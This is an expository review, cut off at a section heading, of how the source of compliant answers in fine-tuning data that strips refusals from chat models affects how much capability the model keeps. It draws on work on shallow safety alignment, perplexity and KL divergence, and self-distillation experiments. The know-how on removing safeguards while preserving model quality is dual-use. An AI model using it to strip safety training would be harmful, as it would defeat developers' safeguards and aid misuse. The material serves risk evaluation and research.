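# The source of training answers in safety removal and its effect on model quality

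## Where the answers in removal data come from

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but further training can weaken these refusals. One way to do this is to train the model on *removal data*, which pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. An answer paired with a prompt in a training example is a *completion*, and its *provenance* is whoever or whatever wrote it. The writer may be a person, a weaker model that never had safety training, or the *target model*, which is the model under training. The question here is whether provenance affects how much fluency, knowledge and reasoning the target model keeps once its refusals are gone.

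The source of the training answers matters mainly to people who test models for danger. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them, so testing the model with its refusals intact reveals little about what someone determined to misuse it could get from it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's dangerous capabilities before and after its safeguards are removed, and calls the difference the safety gap. The comparison assumes that removal takes away only the refusals. If the evaluator's training data also makes the model clumsier or worse at reasoning, a more careful adversary would have a more capable model than the one tested, and the evaluator will underestimate the risk.

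Few studies of safety removal vary only the source of the answers. Most of what researchers know about how the source of answers affects a model comes from school mathematics and short programming exercises, so applying it to removal data is an inference.

### How training adds refusals and takes them away

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to. Developers then apply *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of given answers to given prompts, and usually follow it with a stage that rewards the responses people prefer. The model learns to refuse in both stages. In SFT, the developer mixes ordinary question-and-answer pairs with harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*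 (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the mix was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

The model learns a rather narrow behavior this way. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted how often responses began with the same five words. The most common opening appeared in around 1% of responses to ordinary instructions and more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

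*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. A base model made to begin its response with a stock refusal phrase also mostly went on to refuse, so changing the opening words is enough to produce most of the visible safety. The paper attributes this to the usual training, which never pushes the change beyond the opening. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward stage would penalise.

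Compliance examples work through the same mechanism in reverse. SFT has no separate mechanism for safety. It raises the probability of whatever answer the data supply, so if that answer starts by complying, a refusal in that position becomes less likely. Qi and Panda's group found that the training signal from such examples is strongest on the opening tokens, where the refusal occurs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had already shown that small harmful datasets weaken refusals, including on kinds of request absent from the data. A policy brief on that work, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), concludes that the training uncovers behaviour the model was already capable of rather than teaching it anything new.

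If that is right, the content of the completions is in a sense incidental to the removal. But SFT trains the model on every token of a completion, so the model learns the author's sentence length, layout, vocabulary, mistakes and habits of explanation as well as the opening.

### Three kinds of author

People write tersely when they know the subject. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compared human and GPT-4 solutions to the same algebra problems. The human solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 327. One problem asks for the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution applies the distance formula in one line, then adds that 8 and 15 belong to a well-known Pythagorean triple, so the answer has to be 17. GPT-4 states the theorem, defines its symbols, substitutes the numbers and simplifies one line at a time. Both solutions are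 correct, but the human one skips steps and contains an aside, as human answers do.

Human writers also differ more from one another, though this depends on the measure. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reviews a comparison in which human texts had more varied grammar but models' texts used a wider range of words.

A weaker model without safety training may be a base model, or a chat model whose developer left out the refusals. It will probably make more errors and reason less reliably than a stronger target, but its style is harder to predict. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models write less like humans than base models do, and in the *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human texts overall. A base model's completions may therefore read more like a person's writing than like the target's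 polished chat style.

The target's own completions match its length, tone and layout because the target wrote them, but they can be no more reliable than the target is. The target will answer harmless questions but not requests that it refuses, which is one reason the clean comparisons of provenance come from harmless tasks. Researchers call completions *self-generated* when they sample them from the target, usually before training starts. *On-policy* is a stricter term for completions sampled from the model as it currently stands during training. All other completions are *off-policy*, including those from an earlier version of the same model.

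This last distinction between authors is substantial, because each chat model evidently has its own stable style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five commercial chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Among four smaller open models, instructions to keep answers short or free of formatting only lowered its accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0% and 91.4% respectively. It could tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the chat version in 96.8% of cases. With only the first token of a response, it still reached about 50%. It could barely distinguish between different ways of sampling from the same model.

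### A good answer and a probable answer

The quality of a completion is easily confused with its probability under the target model. Quality is whether the answer is correct, complete and soundly argued, which depends only on the question and the answer. Probability is how likely the target model would have been to produce that exact text, so the same completion can be probable under one model and improbable under another.

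The four answers below respond to the question "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve cost?" They are invented, and only a measurement on a particular model could confirm which column each belongs in.

| | Probable under a typical chat model | Improbable under a typical chat model |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | "Twelve pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. Each group costs £2, so the total is 4 × £2 = £8." | "Eight quid. Dozen's four lots, two a lot." |
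| **Poor** | "Each pen costs £2 ÷ 3 = £0.60. So twelve pens cost 12 × £0.60 = £7.20." | "twelve twos, 24, less a bit for bulk" |

A careful person's answers will often belong in the top right cell. The target model's own answers belong in the left-hand column, in the upper or lower row depending on its ability. A weaker model's answers can belong in any cell. So when two datasets have different authors and one leaves a model in better condition, either property could explain the difference. An experiment has to hold one property constant to learn about the other.

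The measure of probability comes straight out of SFT. At each position in the completion the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *per-token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A token with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. SFT adjusts the weights to reduce these losses. *Perplexity* is the exponential of their average over the completion:

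$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the completion of *n* tokens, and *θ* the model's weights. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that its uncertainty was, on average, that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Because of the logarithm, a few unlikely tokens can raise perplexity a lot. Three tokens at probability 0.9 have a perplexity of 1.1, and adding a fourth at 0.01 raises it to 3.4.

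*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of three kinds of answers to the same problems under Llama 3 8B Instruct. For a set of short Python exercises, the human solutions averaged 4.83, the model's rewordings of those solutions 1.69, and the model's own solutions, filtered for agreement with the reference, 1.16. For competition mathematics, the averages were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. In one example, the human and the model solve a problem about the roots of a quadratic by the same steps. Their solutions differ in little more than the names of the roots and a mention of Vieta's formulas, but the human version contains more tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

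Text from other chat models is closer to the target model than human text is, but not as close as the target's own text, at least on the tasks Ren's group tested. The group had GPT-4 correct drafts with as few changes as possible, then measured the perplexity of the results under Mistral 7B. Averaged over five datasets, perplexity was 2.47 for Mistral's corrected drafts, 3.51 for Llama 2's corrected drafts, and 3.81 for answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch. It was higher still for human answers. It is doubtful that this ordering holds for a weak base model, since such models can be close to human writing.

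Perplexity is a poor measure of answer quality. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers to grade-school arithmetic problems and sorted the paraphrases into two sets, with perplexities of 2.20 and 5.58 under Mistral, although the paraphrases were all meant to preserve the meaning. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) shows that deliberately repetitive answers have a lower perplexity than GPT-4's ordinary ones.

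The repetitive answers also show that perplexity is an imperfect measure of *distribution mismatch*, the gap between the text in the training data and the text the target model would produce. Text that is more predictable than anything the model would normally write is also mismatched, even though its perplexity is low. Low perplexity is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a completion resembles the target model's own writing.

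Stock refusals are also improbable text. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74 under the base model Llama-3-8B, compared with 1.23 for safe responses tailored to each prompt. They think this helps explain why later training overwrites refusals so easily, but they acknowledge that their measurement does not separate probability from length or relevance to the prompt. Their experiments used answers meant to make a model safe, so they are suggestive at best about removal data.

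### What a model keeps, and how to tell

*Forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Whether improbable completions cause more of it depends on how much training on them changes the model. The size of any effect also depends on which of four kinds of test researchers use.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the easiest measure to run. Dombrowski's group compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its first token and counts the highest as its answer, which gives a result even for a model that would otherwise refuse. This tests stored knowledge reasonably well, but a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph can still pass, because the test doesn't require it to write sentences.

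Open questions graded by a person or another model are closer to real use than multiple-choice tests. Dombrowski and colleagues put 100 harmless trivia questions to Llama 3 models and used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. After removal by SFT, answers typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's, with smaller losses in larger models, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. *Refusal ablation*, which weakens refusals by editing the weights without training on completions, left the scores almost unchanged. The results show that an evaluator using only multiple-choice tests would have missed the damage, but because the experiment compares removal methods, it cannot show that the damage depended on who wrote the completions. A judge may also mark down a correct answer for being blunt or unformatted, which makes a change of style look like a loss of ability.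 The test is also limited because trivia requires very little reasoning.

To test reasoning, evaluators mostly use mathematics and programming problems with answers that a script can check. The script checks only the final answer. Ren and colleagues read self-generated answers to commonsense questions after the answers had passed an automatic check, and found that many reached the right choice through unsound reasoning. Scripts can also be too strict. The same group left out some comparisons on coding tasks because models not trained in the required answer format had trouble following it, and a score of zero would have reflected that trouble.

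In multi-step tool tasks, the model uses software to do things like search files, run a program, read the error message and try again. Small losses of reliability add up over the steps. If a task takes twenty steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of its attempts, and one at 95% finishes about 36%. (Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true drop is probably smaller.) A four-point loss could easily go unnoticed in a set of 100 trivia questions. But tool tasks are slow and expensive to run, which keeps the samples small, and a failed result alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The model may have lost the knowledge, lost track of a long task, or forgotten the exact syntax that the tool expects.

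## Why unfamiliar text moves a model further

A model has to change more to reproduce answers from another source than to reproduce its own, even when both sets are correct, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. The theory rests on short derivations and on very small models trained on harmless tasks. None of it uses data from safety removal, so applying it there is an inference.

### The pull of a single token

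To choose the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If token *v* has logit *z<sub>v</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If *y* is the token in the training answer, the gradient of its per-token loss, −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, on each logit is

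$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction from its gradient, so a token's logit rises when its gradient is negative and falls when it is positive.

A training token with probability 0.9 (a loss of 0.105 nats) has a gradient of −0.1 on its own logit. For a token with probability 0.01 (4.6 nats), the gradient is −0.99, so the upward push is about ten times as strong. The gradients at each position add up to zero, so training pushes the other tokens' logits down by the same total amount. For the likely token, that downward push is small and falls on alternatives that already had little probability, while for the unlikely token it falls mainly on whatever the model would have written instead.

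The gradient on a training token's logit can never exceed 1 in size. A token with probability 0.0001 has a gradient of −0.9999, hardly different from the −0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, although its loss is twice as high. But the gradient stays large for longer, because the token's logit must rise by 9.2 relative to the others to reach a probability of one half, compared with 4.6 for the token at 0.01.

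The model computes these logits from weights that it also uses for every other kind of text, so training that makes one phrase more likely in one answer can alter answers to unrelated prompts.

Style alone can make many tokens in a dataset unlikely. Someone who answers the pens question with "Eight quid" gives the same sum as a model that writes "the total is £8". The model has no arithmetic to learn from that answer, but it may have given both "Eight" and "quid" a probability near 0.01. In an invented answer of 100 tokens, with 95 at probability 0.9 and five at 0.01, the five unlikely tokens supply about a third of the total pull and 70% of the loss. If twenty of the 100 tokens are unlikely, they supply 71% of the pull and 92% of the loss. An author's habits also recur from answer to answer, so their pulls are likely to add up over a dataset, while those of incidental word choices partly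 cancel.

Some unlikely tokens probably do more harm than others. A model may give a token a probability of 0.01 because it has spread its probability evenly over a hundred candidates, or because it has put 0.95 on one other token. The gradient on the training token is −0.99 in both cases. But the downward push is divided among 99 alternatives when the model was undecided, and falls almost entirely on one token when it was confident. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and found a large cluster of these tokens in ordinary SFT data, in sharp contrast to text sampled from the model. In a pilot experiment, the researchers excluded from the loss every token that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are). This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

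*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) points out that an unlikely token may be something the model needs to learn, or noise that conflicts with something it already does well, and that the log loss amplifies both. A completion that corrects a real mistake can produce the same gradient as one that only swaps "therefore" for "so".

### Text the model would have written anyway

The model's own writing also contains unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred draws, and when it does, its gradient is −0.99 as before. But in the other 99 draws the same logit has a gradient of +0.01, and the two effects cancel. More generally, if an author uses token *v* at some position with frequency *q<sub>v</sub>*, the average gradient on its logit is

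$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}\right] = p_v - q_v$$

A human author who uses the 0.01 token a fifth of the time produces an average gradient of −0.19. When the model is the author, *q* equals *p* and the average is zero for every token. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, derive the same result for the model's weights *θ*:

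$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)\right] = \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The middle step works because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument holds for whole answers as well as single tokens, so the expected first update from the model's own unfiltered samples is zero.

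The loss on those samples isn't zero, however. The average loss on any author's text has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

*H*(*q*) is the entropy of the author's writing, which training cannot reduce. The KL term is the excess loss from the mismatch between the author's distribution and the model's. An author's writing can therefore be hard to predict without moving the model on average, provided that the model is uncertain in the same places and to the same degree.

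In practice, this result often does not hold, for several reasons. One is the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Training on those samples then raises the most likely token's logit, with an average gradient of −0.21, and lowers the other two. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. A discarded token never appears in the data, so every example pushes its logit down. Zhang, Bai and colleagues show that this downward push never quite disappears, however long training lasts.

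These distortions sometimes help. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, which they sampled with an altered temperature and without the least likely tokens. Its first-attempt success rate on the LiveCodeBench v6 programming test rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and five other models also improved. The researchers think training suppressed stray tokens where only one continuation is right, while leaving the model free to vary where several would work. But *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored below its starting level on two versions of the same test after training on its own unfiltered answers, and above it when the model first checked and filtered them. Training on self-generated text can evidently make a model better or worse. The zero result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only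 the average first update on unaltered samples.

Chance also matters, because a real dataset is finite. In 50 draws, a token with probability 0.9 should appear 45 times, but its observed frequency will typically be off by about 0.04, which is enough to produce an update. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a 2025 test in which the company's researchers sampled answers to chat prompts from Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 1 and fine-tuned the same model on them. The model's score for following instructions fell at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that each batch moves the model slightly by chance, so the remaining samples come from an earlier version of it and the training becomes off-policy.

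That explanation is plausible but seems incomplete. Once the model has moved, training on new samples from the starting version should on average move it back, since reducing the loss on them reduces KL(start ‖ current). The damage can build up only if random errors accumulate faster than this correction removes them. Large update steps or repeated passes over the same few answers could cause this.

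The number of updates since a sample was drawn also only partly determines how stale it is. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the mismatch between the current model and the one that wrote the answer accumulates over the answer's earlier tokens. If an update raises the probability of every token in a 200-token answer by 1%, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of about 7.

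### What selection costs

People usually fine-tune a model to change it in some respect. One way to do this with self-generated data is to sample many answers and keep only those with the desired property.

Consider a chat model that wrongly refuses harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Suppose it answers this question a quarter of the time and refuses otherwise. The trainer discards the refusals and keeps the answers. If *S* is the set of all responses that answer the question, and *p*(*S*) is the probability that the model produces one of them, then the kept responses have the distribution

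$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for } y \in S$$

The ratio of *q* to *p* is the same for every kept response, so the KL divergence is easy to calculate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{y\in S} q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{1}{p(S)}$$

With *p*(*S*) at one quarter, this is ln 4, or 1.39 nats per answer, regardless of the answer's length. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, all 1.39 nats fall on that token. The rest is text the model would have written anyway once it had started to answer, so the expected gradient there is zero.

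Now suppose someone else writes the answers and their text has an excess loss of 0.5 nats per token under the model. Excess loss adds up along an answer, so 200 tokens come to 100 nats, about 72 times as much. The 0.5 figure is illustrative but plausible. Wu and colleagues' perplexities for competition mathematics imply that the loss on human solutions is about 0.6 nats per token higher than on the model's own, though some of that difference will reflect how unpredictable human writers are rather than mismatch.

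Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no other set of answers can be closer than the filtered samples. For any distribution *r* that always answers the question,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) + \log\frac{1}{p(S)}$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when *r* is the filtered distribution *q*. In the example, the minimum price of always answering is 1.39 nats. The outside author's text costs 100, so the remaining 98.6 nats pay for everything else that distinguishes the author's answers from the model's. That includes layout and vocabulary, but it could also include facts that the model didn't know.

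Filtering for one property doesn't improve the others. If half of the model's answers are wrong, half of the kept answers will be wrong too. The trainer can also filter for correctness, which leaves an eighth of the original responses and raises the divergence from the original model to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Filtering can't supply a response that the model never produces, so the trainer has to get it from another source.

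All of these figures use KL(new ‖ start), which averages over the responses in the new distribution. They measure the distance to the target distribution defined by the training data, and a short training run may cover only part of that distance. The reverse divergence, KL(start ‖ new), is infinite because the starting model often refuses and the filtered distribution never does. It would be finite for a trained model. If the model still refuses 1% of the time and is otherwise unchanged, KL(new ‖ start) is 1.32 nats and KL(start ‖ new) is 2.89 nats.

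### Two directions of KL

SFT reduces KL(target ‖ model), which researchers call the *forward* KL. The other main method of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When RL includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it amounts to reducing the *reverse* KL, KL(model ‖ target). The target in that case is the starting distribution *p*<sub>0</sub> reweighted by the reward *r*(*y*):

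$$\pi^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this target approaches the filtered distribution from the last example as the penalty weakens. SFT on filtered samples and RL can therefore train a model toward almost the same distribution.

Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the routes differ in whose answers they average over. Forward KL averages over the target's answers and reverse KL over the model's. Suppose the target gives half its probability to a kind of answer that the model produces one time in a thousand. That answer adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001), or 3.1 nats, to the forward KL, but almost nothing to the reverse KL. Training on forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the target (*mode covering*), while a model trained on reverse KL can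 settle on some part of the target and neglect the rest (*mode seeking*).

On that reasoning, SFT ought to forget less than RL, because it should keep some probability on everything. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the opposite in language models and built a simulation to explain why. Each "answer" in the simulation is a position on a number line, and the ideal model has two Gaussian peaks. The peak centred at −3 holds three quarters of the probability and represents old knowledge, while the peak centred at 3.5 holds the remaining quarter and represents the new task. The researchers measured how much of each peak the model's own curve overlapped, from 0 to 1. They trained the model until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

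In one version, the model was a single Gaussian that started over the old peak. Forward KL lost 0.64 of the old overlap and reverse KL lost 0.70. Both did badly because a single Gaussian can't cover two separate peaks well. Forward KL did slightly better because it widened the curve as it moved, which left more of it over the old peak. This agrees with the usual expectation that SFT, which minimizes forward KL, forgets less.

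The order reversed when the model had two peaks. One started at −3.5, near the old peak, and the other at 0.5, some way short of the new target. With forward KL, all the training samples came from the new target. The model's second peak stretched to cover them, and the old peak then lost probability because no samples came from there. The old overlap fell by 0.12. With reverse KL, the second peak moved to the target and the old one stayed largely intact.

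Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-peaked version because they have many separate kinds of response. That is reasonable, but the result depends on the experiment's settings. The forward KL run used a learning rate fifteen times that of the reverse KL run, and at the lower rate it failed to learn the new peak. Reverse KL also began to forget when the distance between the model's second peak and the target increased from 3 units to between 4 and 6. Training on the model's own output seems to protect old abilities only if the model already does something fairly close to what the trainer wants.

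Another weakness of the simulation is that it changes the source of the samples and the direction of the KL at the same time, so it can't show whether SFT on the model's own samples would have behaved more like the forward run or the reverse run.

### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* starts from the observation that most tasks have many equally good solutions. For example, a model can explain a proof correctly in many ways, some much closer than others to what it would have written before training. The paper argues that RL tends to find the solutions closest to the starting model, while SFT moves the model toward its training answers, however far away they are.

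The argument treats RL with a success-or-failure reward as a cycle of two steps. The model generates answers and keeps the successes, which, by the result on filtering, is the smallest possible move to a distribution that always succeeds. Then the model fits itself to those successes, which is ordinary SFT. After that it generates new answers and the cycle repeats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the process converges on

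$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *π*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, *P*\* is the set of distributions that always succeed, and *Π* is the set that the model is able to represent. So of all the perfect solutions within the model's reach, training arrives at the one nearest to where it began.

Each cycle is SFT on correct answers that the model has just written. The protection comes from those answers, so a trainer could in principle get it without RL. However, the proof requires that a perfect solution exists within *Π*, that the total error across the fitting steps is finite, and that *Π* has a particular geometric form. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have that form, so a real model may not converge exactly on the nearest solution.

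### The experiment with handwritten digits

To test whether distance from the starting model determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld's group needed a task small enough that they could train networks on it to completion hundreds of times. They created ParityMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, by changing the question to whether the digit is even or odd. The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. For an image of a 6, it can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

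The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it could still classify clothing. Some runs used RL with a reward for correct parity. Others used SFT with correct labels from three sources. If the starting network divided its probability equally among the five even digits, the distances for an even image would be as follows.

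| Source of the SFT labels | Label for an even digit | KL(labels ‖ start) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed label | Always 0 | ln 5 = 1.61 nats |
| Two labels | 0 or 4, at random | ln 2.5 = 0.92 nats |
| "Oracle" | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, in the network's own proportions | 0 nats |

Like a writer with a strong personal style, an annotator who labels every even digit 0 is always right but gives answers far from what the network would have produced. The oracle labels come from the correct distribution nearest to the starting network, which is in effect the network's own probabilities with the wrong answers removed, like the filtered answers of the over-refusing model.

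SFT on the fixed and paired labels forgot more about clothing than RL did at the same accuracy, while SFT on the oracle labels forgot less. When the researchers used SFT on labels from a network already trained with RL, the result matched RL. The amount of forgetting depended on where the labels came from, even though the SFT runs used the same questions, network and training method, and every label was correct. This is the closest the theory comes to a direct test of whether the source of the labels matters.

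The researchers then plotted forgetting against KL(start ‖ tuned), measured on the digit images, for about 500 runs of each method. All the methods fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). (Shenfeld's group also calls this the forward KL, but it compares the tuned model with its starting point rather than with a target.) KL in the other direction gave an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved gave only 0.34 to 0.58. A model can evidently change its weights a lot without forgetting much, as long as its answers stay similar.

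The group also found that individual training steps that produced a larger shift in KL tended to point more directly towards worse performance on clothing. This makes it less likely that KL and forgetting rise together only because both increase with the length of training.

### From ten labels to a language model

The relationship is weaker in larger models. The R² was 0.71 in the same paper's language-model runs, and Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in theirs, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't explain why a shift in KL on the new task should disrupt old knowledge, and don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

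The digit task leaves out much of what makes real completions differ. Its answers are one label long, so mismatch can't build up over hundreds of tokens. Its labels are also all equally good, so the task can't show when the benefit of learning from an answer outweighs the harm from mismatch. A careful expert's answers may teach enough to justify training on them even if they are far from the model's own, while a weaker model's answers may be just as far away and teach nothing.

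A more basic problem with using KL to measure damage is that it counts every change in probability alike. Suppose a trainer taught a model to begin every answer with a word that it would otherwise use once in a billion answers. That would add 20.7 nats of KL but probably leave the model's algebra intact. Teaching the model to give a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, when it had assigned that answer a probability of 0.05, would add only 3 nats.

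## Experiments that keep the questions and change who wrote the answers

The most direct way to test how the source of training answers affects a model is to train two copies on the same questions, one with answers from an outside author and the other with answers in the model's own words. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, but always with harmless questions, so the results are direct evidence about forgetting and only indirect evidence about safety removal.

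### Rewording the answers

The idea comes from Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They suspected that fine-tuning harms chat models mainly because the training answers don't resemble what the model would write. So they had the model write its own response to each question, using the original answer as a guide, and trained it on those responses. For arithmetic problems, a script restored the original answer whenever the model's final number differed from the original's.

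A rewording falls somewhere between an outside author's answer and a self-generated one, because the model puts the original's content in its own words. In response to a request for three types of machine learning algorithm, the original answer lists them in one sentence, while the rewording is a numbered list with a few sentences of explanation under each. For a problem about money earned from washing cars, both versions contain the same three calculations, and the rewording only adds "Here is the response" at the start and joins the steps into sentences.

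The group ran most of its experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. Four of the seven datasets contain general instructions: Alpaca, with answers from OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003; Dolly, with answers from people; LIMA, a small curated collection; and OpenHermes, with answers mostly from GPT-4. The other three each cover one skill: grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), writing correct calls to software functions (OpenFunctions), and programming (MagiCoder).

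The researchers measured general quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003 and picks the better response to each. They also sent the model harmful requests, first alone and then with extra text meant to defeat refusals, and counted the safe responses. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the original answers, followed by the percentage for the rewordings.

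| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate | Safe responses | Safe responses under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.0 | 99.8 | 88.9 |
| Alpaca | 27.6 / 65.1 | 86.5 / 96.2 | 52.7 / 86.2 |
| Dolly | 22.1 / 61.6 | 81.7 / 96.4 | 26.5 / 69.6 |
| LIMA | 41.3 / 59.4 | 81.4 / 94.4 | 58.1 / 78.1 |
| OpenHermes | 65.3 / 72.9 | 91.5 / 96.0 | 61.5 / 87.5 |
| OpenFunctions | 35.5 / 67.7 | 98.3 / 99.2 | 87.3 / 94.4 |
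| GSM8K | 23.4 / 66.7 | 82.1 / 87.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 |
| MagiCoder | 76.5 / 76.1 | 96.7 / 97.9 | 83.7 / 88.7 |

(The Dolly row uses one of two versions of the rewriting instruction. The other gave 57.5, 97.3 and 72.7.)

Training on the original answers lowered the win rate by more than 24 points on five of the seven datasets, while training on reworded answers never lowered it by more than about 7 points in the table. The model trained on arithmetic with the original solutions won 23.4% of its comparisons, while the one trained with reworded solutions won 66.7%, slightly more than before training.

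Individual skills suffered less. Before training, the model solved 29.4% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems and 13.4% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. After training on OpenFunctions with the original answers, it solved 21.5% and 9.8%. With rewordings it solved 29.1% and 15.2%, and it also scored slightly higher on OpenFunctions itself (36.6% against 34.8%). The arithmetic gap between original answers and rewordings is about 100 problems out of 1,319, too many to attribute to chance. The programming gap is only nine tasks and could well be noise. Scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge hardly changed in either condition, and Dombrowski's group later found much the same after safety removal.

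Yang and colleagues also trained the model on mixtures of original and reworded answers. As the share of reworded answers rose, the model's responses stayed closer to those of the starting model, and its scores for arithmetic, safety and general quality improved. This steady trend is better evidence that the wording caused the difference than a comparison of two runs would be.

Most of these runs used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. When the group trained all of the model's weights on GSM8K, the win rates were similar, at 23.0% with the original solutions and 61.2% with rewordings. The win rate of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 86.8% to 40.3% with the originals and to 75.9% with rewordings. The effect was much smaller in the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training on OpenFunctions, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.6% to 77.8% with the originals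 and to 79.5% with rewordings, while its win rate rose with both sets of answers.

Rewording didn't always help. Training on MagiCoder's original answers raised the win rate by 10 points, and rewordings did no better. Training on OpenHermes's originals left the win rate almost unchanged. The model solved 17.1% of the programming tasks after training on Dolly's original answers, but only 14.0% and 14.6% after training on the two sets of rewordings. So answers from an outside author don't necessarily make a model worse. OpenHermes's answers came mostly from a much stronger model, so they may have been better than Llama 2's own, and they were probably also closer to its style than human answers would have been. Either difference could explain the OpenHermes result, and the experiment can't separate them. Alpaca's answers also came from a model, but an older one that often wrote a single sentence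 where Llama 2 would have written a page.

### Refusals survive as well

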